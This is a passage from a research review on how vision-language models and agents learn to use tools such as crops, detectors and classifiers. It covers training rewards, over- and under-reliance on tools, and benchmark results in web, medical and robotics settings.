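| Training | Accuracy | Attempts that used the tool, start to end |
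|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | 59.2% | 20% to 2% |
| Outcome-only reward, tool banned | 58.1% | 0% |
| Bonus for calling | 59.9% | 20% to 100% |
| Outcome-only reward plus encouragement to vary | 62.9% | 20% to 3% |
| The same encouragement, tool banned | 57.8% | 0% |

Kim and colleagues call the fall in the first row *tool-use collapse*. The collapse isn't necessarily a fault. With the bonus, the model called a tool in every attempt, but accuracy was less than one point higher, so the calls it had dropped can't have helped much. Objects in 3DSRBench also vary widely in size, whereas those in V\* are mostly tiny, so many 3DSRBench questions don't require a closer look.

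Yet banning the tool throughout training lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, even though the model allowed to use it had nearly stopped doing so by the end. Kim and colleagues compare tools to scaffolding. They argue that early crops expose the model to a wider range of evidence, and that it keeps the benefit after it stops cropping. The drop in accuracy is weak support by itself, because two training runs can easily differ by that much. In the MED control, Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.8 points higher with the tool banned.

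The last two rows of the table are stronger evidence. "Encouragement to vary" means entropy regularisation, which adds a term to the training objective that keeps the model from settling too early on one way of writing its reasoning. It raised accuracy by almost four points when the tool was available but didn't help when the tool was banned. Applying it for only the first 60 of 100 steps still produced 62.5% accuracy, which fits the idea that early exploration matters most.

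The bonus led the model to crop the same places more often instead of producing that kind of exploration. The model trained with it made about three times as many crops per question as the model trained without it, but its crops overlapped one another just as much.

The pattern also appeared with other data and tools. On a larger set of 6,000 spatial questions, tool use fell from about 40% to nearly zero. A different agent also stopped calling its tools, which included a text reader and a detector, under an outcome-only reward on VQA-RAD, the medical set from the audit of Claude models.

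### Lazy perception

If a model can often answer correctly by guessing from a blurry overview, training does little to teach it the harder skill of searching the image. *Starve to Perceive* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this *lazy perception*. Its remedy keeps the outcome-only reward but shrinks every image the model receives during training to a limited number of visual tokens, usually about a sixth of the original photograph's. The limit applies to crops too, but the system cuts each crop from the full-resolution original before shrinking it, so a small crop shows detail that the overview can't.

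The model first imitated 7,000 trajectories made under this limit, then trained on 19,000 questions with reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues gave another copy the same imitation training but lifted the limit during reinforcement learning. The model that kept the limit cropped in every attempt on about 50% of questions, compared with 40% for the other. Their average accuracy on ordinary, full-size images was almost the same, at 64.6% and 64.5%.

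The limit made the model crop more often without making it noticeably more accurate, at least at this stage. The benefit was clearer during imitation, where models trained on the same trajectories with full-size images scored 3.75 points lower on HR-Bench 4K and 6 points lower on the 8K version. Wu and colleagues didn't replace the crops to test whether the answers depended on them, so the extra cropping doesn't prove that the model became less lazy.

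A third copy was trained with reinforcement learning under the limit, without the imitation stage. It soon stopped cropping and answered from the blurry overview. Making a tool necessary doesn't teach a model to use it if the model rarely uses it well at first, because the reward then has few successful crops to reinforce.

### Do models misjudge what they know?

A model might also call tools too often because it underestimates its own ability. Zeng and colleagues studied this in text-only models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. They measured ability by having each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without the tool, then counted its calls when it had the tool. Calls did not become rarer as tool-free accuracy rose, as they should if models judged their ability well. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls on problems that it almost always solved unaided.

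Zeng and colleagues call this a "knowledge epistemic illusion", but the calls don't show what the model estimated. A model might call a tool even when it estimated that it could solve the problem alone, since calls carried no penalty. Zeng and colleagues also trained models to prefer trajectories with few calls, which cut calls by 83% in one model and 23% in another and slightly raised accuracy. This shows that many calls were unneeded, but not that the models' estimates of their own abilities had improved, because the training directly favoured fewer calls.

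Zeng and colleagues have stronger evidence on rewards. Under an outcome-only reward, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per problem. They then continued training with a penalty of 0.05 for each call in a correct attempt, using 32 attempts per problem to make efficient solutions easier to find.

| Test | Outcome-only: accuracy | Outcome-only: calls | With penalty: accuracy | With penalty: calls |
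|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition) | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

Nearly all of the calls on school arithmetic were unneeded. The competition results are mixed. The four-point loss in 2024 could be chance, since each test has only 30 problems, or the penalty could have removed some useful calls.

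### Does outcome-only reward cause the fault?

The hypothesis from Wang and colleagues covers both calls whose results have no effect and calls that continue after the model is confident, but the models they examined don't fit it neatly. DeepEyes, whose crops had the least effect, was trained with a bonus for calling tools. Mini-o3 was trained with an outcome-only reward and had the largest share of trajectories in which a crop helped and the model stopped promptly. The two models also differ in their training data and in how many calls they make, so this comparison can't confirm or refute the hypothesis.

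Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *When Should a VLM Look?*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate Mini-o3's trajectories, then ran reinforcement learning from that model several times with the same questions and computing budget, changing only the reward. They counted a tool call as *needed* if the model favoured the right answer more after the crop than if it had answered immediately, and as *used* if the real crop helped more than random patches of the same image. The table shows results on V\*; the fourth column is calculated from the two before it.

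| Training | Calls per question | Calls that failed either check | Calls per question that passed both | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.68 | 88.2% | 0.32 | 71.7% |
| Then outcome-only reward | 1.84 | 82.1% | 0.33 | 80.1% |
| Then a reward for calls that pass both checks | 1.78 | 31.4% | 1.22 | 89.5% |

In this experiment, the model picked up the habit of misusing tools through imitation, before reinforcement learning began. Outcome-only reinforcement learning failed to correct the habit. It removed about a third of the pointless calls but added almost no useful ones.

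The third row needs some caution because that model's reward used the same two checks that produced the table. In a separate test that avoids this problem, Peng and colleagues stopped each model at its first tool call and compared its accuracy with the real crop and with no crop. The crop raised the third-row model's accuracy by 6.8 points and lowered the outcome-only model's by 1.1 points.

Tool-use habits from earlier training can last a long time under a reward based only on outcomes. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained only for accuracy stayed near one tool call per question, while models that first went through explicit tool training kept making three to five, even after the tool rewards ended.

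The choice of training questions also matters. Cui and colleagues kept the outcome-only reward but gave the model more questions on which a tool's result changed whether it answered correctly. On such questions, a right or wrong answer is evidence of whether the call helped. Their model beat one trained in the ordinary way on the same data by 2.8 points on V\* and 6.9 on OCRBench. These gains show that an outcome-only reward can work better than it usually does, but they measure accuracy, not how many unneeded calls remained.

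*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) found that text-only agents learned to call a tool in response to a superficial cue in the prompt when, in the training data, that cue usually appeared where the tool was needed. The effect largely disappeared when the cue matched the tool less than about 80% of the time. Rewarding the agents for calling tools only when necessary also removed the effect.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original hypothesis. Outcome-only reward reduces calls that lead to wrong answers, as it did for both Qwen models in the MED experiments. It does little to discourage calls that don't affect whether the answer is right, so these can persist. Whether total calls rise or fall seems to depend on the task. They rose in competition mathematics, where code often helps, and fell on spatial questions, where crops rarely helped. The mathematics results are the best evidence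 that outcome-only reward can create unneeded calls as well as preserve them.

### A matched experiment

A full test would start every run from the same model and use the same questions, tools, call limit and number of attempts. Only the reward would differ between versions: correct answers alone, a bonus for calling a tool, a penalty for each call, or a reward for calls whose results improve the answer. Each version would need several runs, because a difference of a point or so between single runs is weak evidence.

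The researchers would also have to vary the imitation training that comes before the reward training. One set of runs would start with a model that had imitated many pointless calls, and another with a model that had imitated only useful ones. If outcome-only reward creates the fault, pointless calls should become more common even in the second set. If it only preserves the fault, pointless calls should stay common in the first set and rare in the second. Repeating both sets with Cui and colleagues' selection of questions would show how much the results depend on the training data.

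The measurements should be independent of all the rewards. Repeated runs with and without the tool, and tests with replaced crops, would meet that condition.

None of these training studies measured what happens when an expert tool gives a wrong result, so they provide little evidence about misplaced trust. Training may well encourage it, because if a text reader is almost always right, a model that copies it will almost always earn the reward and get little practice at noticing errors. To test this, researchers could train one group of models with a reliable text reader and another with one that sometimes fails in recognisable conditions, such as glare. They could then give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong readings and compare how often each gave up a correct answer.

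## Web, medical and robot agents

Agents take many steps, and each step builds on earlier results. A web agent may fill in a form with a value it looked up two pages earlier, and a robot arm may reach for the spot where its detector located the mug. A wrong result can therefore do more damage than it would when a model answers a single question about a picture, although the agent also has more chances to notice the error. The evidence comes from benchmarks, simulations and trials on a laboratory robot, so it shows how such failures happen but not how common they are in everyday use.

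### Web agents without screenshots

A web agent carries out tasks on websites, such as finding an order or posting a comment. It usually receives each page as text, a screenshot or both. It can click and type, or call a tool that does several steps at once. *The Tool Illusion* (Lou, Peng et al., 2026) compared three such systems on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. Hybrid-Agent has an average of 437 tools per site, all written by people. SkillWeaver has about 88 per site and WALT about 8, and these are scripts written by language models. None of these tools interprets images, but a tool that fetches an order directly means the agent doesn't have to read the page.

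Lou and colleagues tested each system with and without screenshots, providing the page text in both cases. The table shows the share of tasks completed on a shop's administration site and a discussion forum, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

| System and site | No tools: screenshots / none | Loss | With tools: screenshots / none | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALT, shop | 52.2% / 46.2% | 6.0 | 57.1% / 50.0% | 7.1 |
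| WALT, forum | 47.4% / 37.7% | 9.7 | 39.5% / 36.8% | 2.7 |
| SkillWeaver, shop | 43.4% / 37.4% | 6.0 | 42.9% / 38.5% | 4.4 |
| SkillWeaver, forum | 31.1% / 26.4% | 4.7 | 30.2% / 28.3% | 1.9 |
| Hybrid-Agent, shop | 46.7% / 39.6% | 7.1 | 52.7% / 50.5% | 2.2 |
| Hybrid-Agent, forum | 42.5% / 38.7% | 3.8 | 58.5% / 57.5% | 1.0 |

Removing the screenshots always lowered scores, but in five of the six comparisons the drop was smaller when the agent had tools. The average drop was 6.2 points without tools and 3.2 with them. The individual differences are small, and Hybrid-Agent's one-point drop on the forum amounts to a single task.

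Lou and colleagues conclude that tools make agents more robust to missing vision, and Hybrid-Agent's results fit that conclusion well. On the forum, its tools raised the success rate by 16 points with screenshots and by 19 without them. The tools gave the agent another way to do the task, so it needed the screenshot less.

WALT's results on the forum look more like displacement. Screenshots added almost ten points without tools but less than three with them. The agent with both scored eight points lower than the agent with only screenshots and barely beat the agent with neither, so the tools seem to have cancelled most of the benefit of seeing the page.

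The quality of the tools explains much of this. GPT-5-mini had written WALT's scripts, and Lou and colleagues also tried scripts from other models. GPT-5 completed 47.4% of the forum tasks without any scripts, 37.7% with scripts by GPT-4o, 39.5% with those by GPT-5-mini and 48.2% with its own. The agent could have ignored the weaker scripts and browsed normally, but it used them often enough to lose eight to ten points. That is over-reliance on tools, though it doesn't prove that the agent had stopped looking at the page, because a bad script can also waste steps or leave the website in the wrong state. A test in which the tool returns a wrong value while the page shows the right one would help separate these explanations.

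An agent also can't see what a script does while it runs. Lou and colleagues therefore turned SkillWeaver's scripts into written instructions, which a model can adapt or skip. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the scripts or without either, but the much weaker GPT-5-nano didn't benefit in the same way.

### Acting before checking

Some actions can't be undone, so an agent has to notice a bad result before it acts. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task changes one detail, such as making a tool fail or two sources disagree, so that the agent should stop or ask.

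In one task, the user asks the agent to brief them on a draft law and confirm that the approved version is from 2024. The file's metadata lists 2024, but the official registry lists 2025. The agent should report the conflict and hold off on the briefing.

A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some agents recognised the problem only after doing something irreversible, such as cancelling a flight before finding that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. These scores cover eight kinds of problem, including vague requests, so they don't measure how often agents trust a faulty tool.

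### Finding tumours in complete scans

Medical benchmarks often show a model one well-chosen image. In *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026), an agent instead receives a complete scan and operates the viewing software. It has to answer diagnostic questions and support its answers with evidence, such as the coordinates of a point inside the tumour. The benchmark checks this evidence against hidden annotations.

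The study added two kinds of segmentation tools, which outline structures in a scan. With the interactive kind, the agent must choose the right scan, a starting point and the settings. The automatic kind, VISTA3D, can outline a lung tumour in one call. The table shows how often each model located the tumour.

| Model | Brain MRI: no tool | Brain MRI: interactive | Lung PET/CT: no tool | Lung PET/CT: interactive | Lung PET/CT: VISTA3D |
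|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 85% | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 87% | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 11% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 36% |

VISTA3D helped all three models find lung tumours, which they rarely did unaided. On brain scans, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had little room to improve, the interactive tool made it worse at locating the tumour, but the model's diagnoses improved from 73% to 79% correct.

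Better localisation didn't always produce a well-supported diagnosis. With VISTA3D, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for correct answers backed by valid evidence rose only from 0.14 to 0.22 out of 1, and Qwen's stayed at 0.01.

### A good outline discarded

In one recorded trajectory, an agent had the right result and then abandoned it. The patient had a tumour in the upper lobe of the left lung. The agent used VISTA3D to outline any lung tumour, and the centre of the outline was less than 2 millimetres from the tumour's actual centre.

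The agent then picked a point about 21 centimetres away, on the other side of the body. It prompted VISTA3D with that point and reported the outline it got back as the tumour. Four of its five answers were wrong. It named the wrong lung and missed the cancer's spread to the lymph nodes.

This case combines under-reliance with over-reliance. The agent first rejected a correct tool result in favour of its own mistaken reading, then accepted a tool result that repeated the mistake. The second outline wasn't independent confirmation, because the agent had told the tool where to look. The agent would have done better to trust VISTA3D's first answer, so a general instruction to be more sceptical of tools might not have helped.

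In another case, the agent had to judge whether a brain tumour had grown between two scans. It placed a box at the same screen position on both scans and used a tool to convert screen positions into positions in the body. It then reported diameters to a tenth of a millimetre and a 119% increase in the tumour's size from the converted positions, but the patient was responding to treatment. Although the conversion tool worked properly, the agent never outlined or measured the tumour.

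An unnoticed software error can also affect the agent's final explanation. In a third case, the agent asked the software to align one type of MRI scan, but the software applied the alignment made for another type. The agent's explanation then cited aligned images that weren't the ones on display.

These are single cases, and the agents' behaviour varied widely between runs. When *MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* repeated one alignment task ten times, only three runs completed the expected steps. Repeated segmentation of another case produced anything from a plausible outline to none.

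### Classifiers that fail on different patients

An agent with several expert tools can compare their results. In *Mind the Tool Failures*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent six neural-network classifiers that predict whether a chest X-ray shows a particular condition. The classifiers differed in design and training data, and each was right on some X-rays that all the others got wrong.

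Gan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model to consult the classifiers and estimate the probability of the condition. The closer the estimate was to the truth, the higher the reward. The model also earned a small bonus for being right when most classifiers were wrong, and lost the same amount for being wrong when most were right. Training used more of the X-rays on which the classifiers disagreed.

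The table shows averages over six sets of X-rays. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of true cases a method finds with the share of its positive findings that are correct. It matters because most X-rays don't show any given condition, so a model can be fairly accurate by nearly always answering no.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained and without tools | 72.9% | 0.257 |
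| CheXzero, the best single classifier | 74.7% | 0.510 |
| The best classifier for each condition | 73.4% | 0.518 |
| Majority vote, with ties counted as no | 77.6% | 0.528 |
| Trained agent | 82.2% | 0.578 |

A simple vote among the classifiers did better than any one of them, and the trained agent did better still. Choosing the best classifier for each condition worked poorly because a classifier's accuracy depended on where the X-rays came from. CheXagent was right 80.8% of the time on MIMIC-CXR, one of the two collections used to train the agent, but only 49.2% of the time on RSNA, which the agent hadn't trained on. Choosing by condition also scored 49.2% on RSNA, while the vote scored 74.5%. An agent that learns to trust a tool on one hospital's X-rays could wrongly trust it on another's.

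Gan and colleagues also limited how many classifiers the agent could consult. With a limit of one, the agent scored 78.6%, 81.6% and 50.7% on three of the collections. CheXagent alone scored 78.6%, 80.8% and 50.7%, so the agent was probably consulting CheXagent and repeating its answers. Allowing three classifiers raised average accuracy from 70.3% to 77.6%, and allowing all six added only 0.2 points.

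Gan and colleagues point to a larger possible gain, because an ideal selector that picks a correct classifier whenever one exists would score much higher than any single classifier. That ceiling is misleading for yes/no questions, where at least one of six classifiers guessing independently at random would be right 98% of the time, so the vote is a more realistic baseline.

These comparisons also don't show how much the trained agent relied on its own reading of the X-ray. It may have learned mainly which classifiers to rely on. Its accuracy reward required at least one valid tool result, so it could not earn that reward by answering from the image alone.

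### Noticing that a result doesn't fit

The trained agent in *MEDVISTAGYM* sometimes checked a tool's output against the image. In one microscopy case, the question was about staining along the lining of small tubes in the tissue. A detector returned scattered brown-stained cells, which wasn't necessarily wrong but didn't answer the question. The agent wrote that these cells didn't match the tubes in the question, zoomed in on the tubes, saw continuous staining and answered correctly.

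In a second case, both a segmentation tool and a detector failed to find peroxisomes, tiny structures inside cells. The agent noted that the tools' outputs didn't fit the target and looked at the image directly. It saw that a stain for a peroxisome protein was absent from the altered cells and correctly inferred that peroxisomes weren't forming properly.

In both cases, the agent used its own perception to recover when a tool was unhelpful. But the cases were chosen as illustrations, and the study doesn't report how often this happens. The agent may also have learned to remark on tool failures from its training examples. GPT-5 wrote the reasoning in those examples after being given the correct answer and told to acknowledge when a tool had failed.

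The benchmark results show that tools alone could considerably lower a model's score. With access to the environment's 15 tools but no training, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3 model fell from 54.7% to 38.9% on six medical benchmarks. Part of that drop may come from the environment's prompt, which told models that the image alone was "NOT reliable enough" and required a tool call before any answer. GPT-5 lost three points when given the tools directly, but gained more than four when it used them inside the full environment.

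In an analysis of 100 InternVL3 errors per benchmark, 73.8% involved faulty reasoning after a tool call and 56.7% involved badly chosen inputs, such as the wrong region. Some errors involved both.

Training raised the InternVL3 agent's average to 63.1%, but the change from the original model without tools varied widely by dataset. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 81.4% on SLAKE, a set of radiology questions, but fell from 72.9% to 70.8% on VQA-RAD, the set used in the audit of Claude models.

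### Robots with a failing detector

A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the white mug on the left plate", and produces movements for a robot. *In-Context VLA* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added perception tools to such a model. At key moments, such as when the gripper opens or closes, its system VLA-Talker uses a detector to find the relevant objects and another network to estimate their depth. It then adds a short description to the model's input, for example that the mug is to the right of the gripper and slightly below it.

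When the detector finds nothing or its confidence is low, VLA-Talker sends the image to a separate VLM, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which returns approximate coordinates or a rough description such as "left half of the table". If the VLM can't find the object either, the system leaves out the object's location.

Yang and colleagues tested the fallback by switching off the detector at a random share of the key moments in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

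| How the system finds objects | Detector always available | Off at 30% of key moments | Off at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 96.4% | 87.3% | 70.6% |
| VLM only | 93.5% | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Detector, with VLM as fallback | 97.4% | 95.6% | 93.8% |

The detector-only system's success rate fell by almost 26 points. The VLM-only system stayed near 93%, as expected, since it never used the detector. Its small decline suggests that differences of about a point are noise. The combined system did best at every level because it used the more precise detector when it worked and switched to the more dependable VLM when it didn't.

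This fallback replaces one tool with another, so it doesn't test whether the robot's own model can take over. The detector-only results are a closer test, because the model still had the camera image when the detector was off. With its detector off at 60% of key moments, VLA-Talker's success rate was 20 percentage points below the 90.4% that the same underlying model achieved when trained without tool descriptions. Training with the descriptions may therefore have displaced some of the model's ability to find objects for itself. The missing descriptions may instead have confused it, although it had practised acting without them between key moments.

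The tools still helped when they worked. With objects it hadn't seen in training, VLA-Talker succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the model trained without tools. When objects resembling the target were added, the success rates were 80.3% and 47.6%.

The simulation leaves out the most dangerous kind of error, in which the detector confidently labels the wrong object, such as a bowl, as the mug. The system uses the fallback when the detector returns nothing or reports low confidence, but a confident mistake wouldn't trigger it, so the robot would reach for the bowl. Yang and colleagues did test location errors by randomly shifting the detector's coordinates. The detector-only system's performance fell sharply once the typical shift exceeded about 10 pixels, while the system with the fallback performed much better. But they also lowered the detector's reported confidence as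 the errors grew, and a real detector might not signal its errors this way.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an unfamiliar scene could produce misleading descriptions, which VLA-Talker is designed to "trust and act on". They also tested the method on a real humanoid robot, with 20 attempts at each of eight desk-tidying tasks. When they trained a separate model for each task, the tool descriptions raised the success rate from 41.9% to 58.1%. Those trials measured the tools' benefit in normal operation, without deliberate detector failures.

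## Attempts to make models rely on tools selectively

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by blocking tool calls before they run, rewarding models for making fewer calls, prompting them to look at the image again, and training them to do the tool's job themselves. Most report fewer calls or higher accuracy, but neither result proves that a model has become better at deciding when to call a tool. A model that halves its calls on every kind of question costs less to run, but its decisions have improved only if it drops the calls it didn't need and keeps the ones it did. A model can also call tools rarely and still accept whatever they return.

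### A filter between the model and its tools

ToolGate leaves the model unchanged and puts a small classifier between it and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, the classifier either lets it run or returns a fixed message saying that the system skipped it. The classifier never sees the image or the tool's result. It reads the question, the reasoning so far, earlier calls with their results, and the proposed call. A standard text encoder turns all this into 384 numbers, and nine more record facts such as the step number, the type of tool and whether the agent has used that tool before. Logistic regression multiplies these inputs $x$ by learned weights $w$, adds a constant $b$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

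$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The call runs if the score is at least 0.5.

To train the classifier's weights, Liu and colleagues labeled each call as useful or wasted. They had forced the agent to answer before and after each call, and they labeled a call useful only if that answer went from wrong to right and the agent's final answer was also right. They labeled every other call wasted, even one that helped the agent choose a better crop later. Only 5.5% of calls on the five test benchmarks were useful by this rule, so the training gave each useful call about 17 times the weight of a wasted one. The resulting classifier is weak. Given one useful call and one wasted call, it ranks the useful one higher about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

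They trained one version on other question sets and another on the test benchmarks themselves.

| Agent and gate | Accuracy | Token cost | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, no gate | 70.8% | 100% | 2.73 |
| Gate trained on other questions | 71.2% | 64% | 1.00 |
| Gate trained on the test benchmarks | 72.5% | 67% | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, no gate | 75.2% | 100% | 1.34 |
| Gate trained on other questions | 75.3% | 69% | 0.20 |

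The 1.65-point gain in the third row is doubtful because that gate was probably trained on the test questions. Its training data included 191 trajectories from V\* and 800 from HR-Bench 8K, which match the sizes of the full test sets. The same approach lowered the larger model's accuracy by 1.3 points. The gates trained on other questions provide a fairer test. They greatly reduced the number of calls and cut the text to process by about a third, with no real change in accuracy.

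Some of this reduction in calls requires little judgement about the question. A gate based only on which tool the agent requested cut calls to 1.34 per question and scored 72.1%, so some tools were usually unnecessary for this agent. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 cut calls to 0.31, yet accuracy was 71.5%, still slightly above the agent with no gate. Tools added so little for this agent that almost any method of blocking them would look harmless.

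Asking the model to limit its own tool use worked worse. An instruction to use tools sparingly reduced calls only to 2.40 per question and lowered accuracy by a percentage point. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to report whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

Blocking a call also keeps any error in its result from reaching the agent. But ToolGate can't check the results of the calls it allows, and the agent responds to those results as it did before. Liu and colleagues cite their experiment with false reports about visible objects as a reason to block calls in advance, but that experiment didn't include ToolGate.

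### Choosing a mode before reasoning

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, trained AutoTool, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, to choose whether to use its zoom tool. AutoTool begins each response with a marker that turns the tool on or off. With the tool off, it reasons from the original image alone.

Without intervention, the model drifted towards the no-tool mode early in training, before it had learned to zoom well. Ma and colleagues prevented this with a bonus that favours whichever mode is less common. A right answer earns 0.8 in either mode, plus the bonus. If $F$ is the share of attempts in the current batch with tools on, the bonus is $1.7 - F$ with tools on and $0.7 + F$ with tools off. When 80% of attempts use tools, for example, the bonuses are 0.9 and 1.5. For the last 20 of the 80 training steps, both are fixed at 1.2 so that the model can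 settle on its own mix. A wrong answer after a zoom incurs a penalty of half the bonus.

That penalty sets a hurdle for using the tool. In the final steps, a right answer earns 2.0 in either mode, while a wrong one earns 0 without a zoom and −0.6 after one. If the model is right with probability $b$ without zooming and $a$ with it, zooming pays on average only if

$$2a - 0.6(1-a) > 2b, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a > \frac{2b + 0.6}{2.6}$$

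The zoom has to add about 5 percentage points on a question with $b = 0.8$ and about 14 on a harder one with $b = 0.4$, so the penalty discourages zooming most on the questions where the model most needs help. The effect seems small in practice, since changing the penalty's size between 0 and 0.8 moved accuracy by less than a point.

AutoTool scored 90.1% on V\*, compared with 69.1% for the original model. Reinforcement learning on the same data without any tool reached 85.3%, so most of the gain does not come from choosing when to zoom. Overriding the model's choice is a better test of how well it decides when to zoom.

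| Mode during the test | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTool's own choice | 90.1% | 76.9% | 74.0% |
| Tools always on | 89.5% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Tools always off | 86.9% | 75.6% | 72.4% |
| The opposite of its choice | 85.3% | 75.0% | 71.9% |

The first two rows differ only on questions where AutoTool chose not to zoom. Their scores are nearly equal, so zooming would have added almost nothing on those questions. The first and third rows differ only on questions where it chose to zoom, and there the tool added between 1.3 and 3.2 points to the total. This is some of the best evidence that a VLM can learn when a crop is worth taking, though 3.2 points on V\* is only six questions. Choosing when to zoom made AutoTool faster, though no more accurate than zooming every time. It took 25 to 45% less time than DeepEyes on V\*, HR-Bench and a test of whether objects are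 present.

Ma and colleagues also applied their rewards to DeepEyesV2, which writes code and searches the web. Its running time on HR-Bench 4K fell from 56 minutes to 38, and its scores on V\* and HR-Bench rose by 0.7 to 2.6 points. The training method therefore works with several tools. But none of these benchmarks requires a search, so they can't show whether the model still searches when it should.

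One drawback of choosing a mode at the start is that the model must estimate how hard a question is before it has looked closely. When asked how many dogs someone was walking, AutoTool counted three, classified the question as easy and did not use the tool. It missed a fourth dog, a small white one between two larger ones.

### Rewarding restraint only in right answers

A simpler way to discourage calls is to subtract a small penalty for each one from the reward. Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Act Wisely*, argue that this rarely works under GRPO, which divides each attempt's reward by the spread of rewards in its group. Let $\tilde{R}^{\text{acc}}$ and $\tilde{R}^{\text{tool}}$ be an attempt's rewards for accuracy and for restraint, each measured from the group average, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on restraint. When $\alpha$ is small, the spread comes almost entirely from the difference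 between right and wrong answers:

$$A = \frac{\tilde{R}^{\text{acc}} + \alpha \tilde{R}^{\text{tool}}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{\tilde{R}^{\text{acc}}}{\sigma_{\text{acc}}} + \text{a term of order } \alpha$$

A small penalty therefore hardly registers, while a large one also suppresses useful calls.

The argument holds only for groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every attempt in a group is right, the accuracy terms vanish and $\alpha$ cancels out of the fraction, so a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one. This may be why Zeng and colleagues' penalty of 0.05 per call removed most of the calls on school arithmetic, where their model was nearly always right.

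Yan and colleagues compute separate advantages for accuracy and for restraint in calling tools. The accuracy advantage compares all attempts, as usual. The restraint advantage compares only the correct ones, each of which earns a reward of $1/(T+1)$ for $T$ calls. Suppose four of eight attempts are correct and make 0, 0, 1 and 3 calls. Their restraint rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which give advantages of about 0.96, 0.96, −0.58 and −1.35. Training adds this signal with a weight of 0.15. Wrong answers earn no restraint reward, so the model can't gain by giving up early.

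The resulting model, Metis, builds on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and can run code and search for text and images. Yan and colleagues report that its tool-call rate was as low as 2%, compared with 98% under standard GRPO. The table shows how the weight on restraint affected accuracy.

| Weight on restraint | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | Chart reasoning (CharXiv) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 88.7% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 51.0% |
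| 0.10 | 88.0% | 83.5% | 81.0% | 52.7% |
| 0.15 | 91.1% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 54.1% |
| 0.20 | 87.4% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 51.5% |

On V\*, the weights on either side of 0.15 did worse than standard GRPO, so the gain at 0.15 could be luck. Scores in the other three columns improve at every weight, which is firmer evidence that making fewer tool calls didn't hurt performance and may have helped.

The Beacon team's independent tests found that Metis used tools sparingly but not very selectively. It called them only slightly more often on questions it usually failed than on those it could already answer.

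Search tasks made up 36% of the questions in Metis's reinforcement learning, but its main results cover perception, documents and mathematics. They don't show whether a model trained to avoid unnecessary tool calls will still look up a fact that isn't in the image. The tools also worked throughout those experiments, so the results don't show whether the model would defer to a faulty one.

### Five kinds of question

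Judging whether a model skips a tool at the right times requires knowing which questions the tool helps with. *R²* (Zhao, Wang and Yang, 2026) sorted questions by running Qwen3-VL-8B on each one five times with a crop tool and five times without. The table gives the sorting rules and the share of questions in each category for three tests of fine detail.

| Category | Right with tool, of 5 | Right without, of 5 | V\* | VisualProbe | ZoomBench |
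|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-independent | 4–5 | 4–5 | 62.8% | 19.6% | 27.1% |
| Tool-beneficial | 4–5 | 0–2 | 0.0% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Challenging | 0–1 | 0–1 | 17.8% | 54.6% | 35.8% |
| Tool-harmful | 0–2 | 4–5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Ambiguous | Any other result | Any other result | 19.4% | 14.6% | 21.8% |

A question counts as tool-beneficial or tool-harmful only if the model called the tool in at least three of the five attempts. This avoids crediting the tool with answers the model reached without it. The categories depend on the model as well as the question. When Mini-o3 made the attempts with the tool, 12.0% of V\* questions became tool-beneficial.

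Even on a tool-beneficial question, a model may crop the same place twice. To find such calls, Zhao, Wang and Yang take the reasoning $u$ that the model wrote after a crop and compute how likely the model was to write it, first with the real crop $v$ in its context and then with each of three random crops $\tilde{v}_j$. With $h$ as the earlier context and $\ell$ as the average log-probability per token, the dependence score is

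$$d = \ell(u \mid h, v) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \ell(u \mid h, \tilde{v}_j)$$

A score near zero means that the model would have written much the same thing after seeing an irrelevant crop. Unlike Visual Evidence Gain, this measure doesn't require the correct answer, but a misleading crop also scores highly if it changes what the model writes. In FaithEyes, Wang and colleagues instead use the model's own judgment of whether each crop helps.

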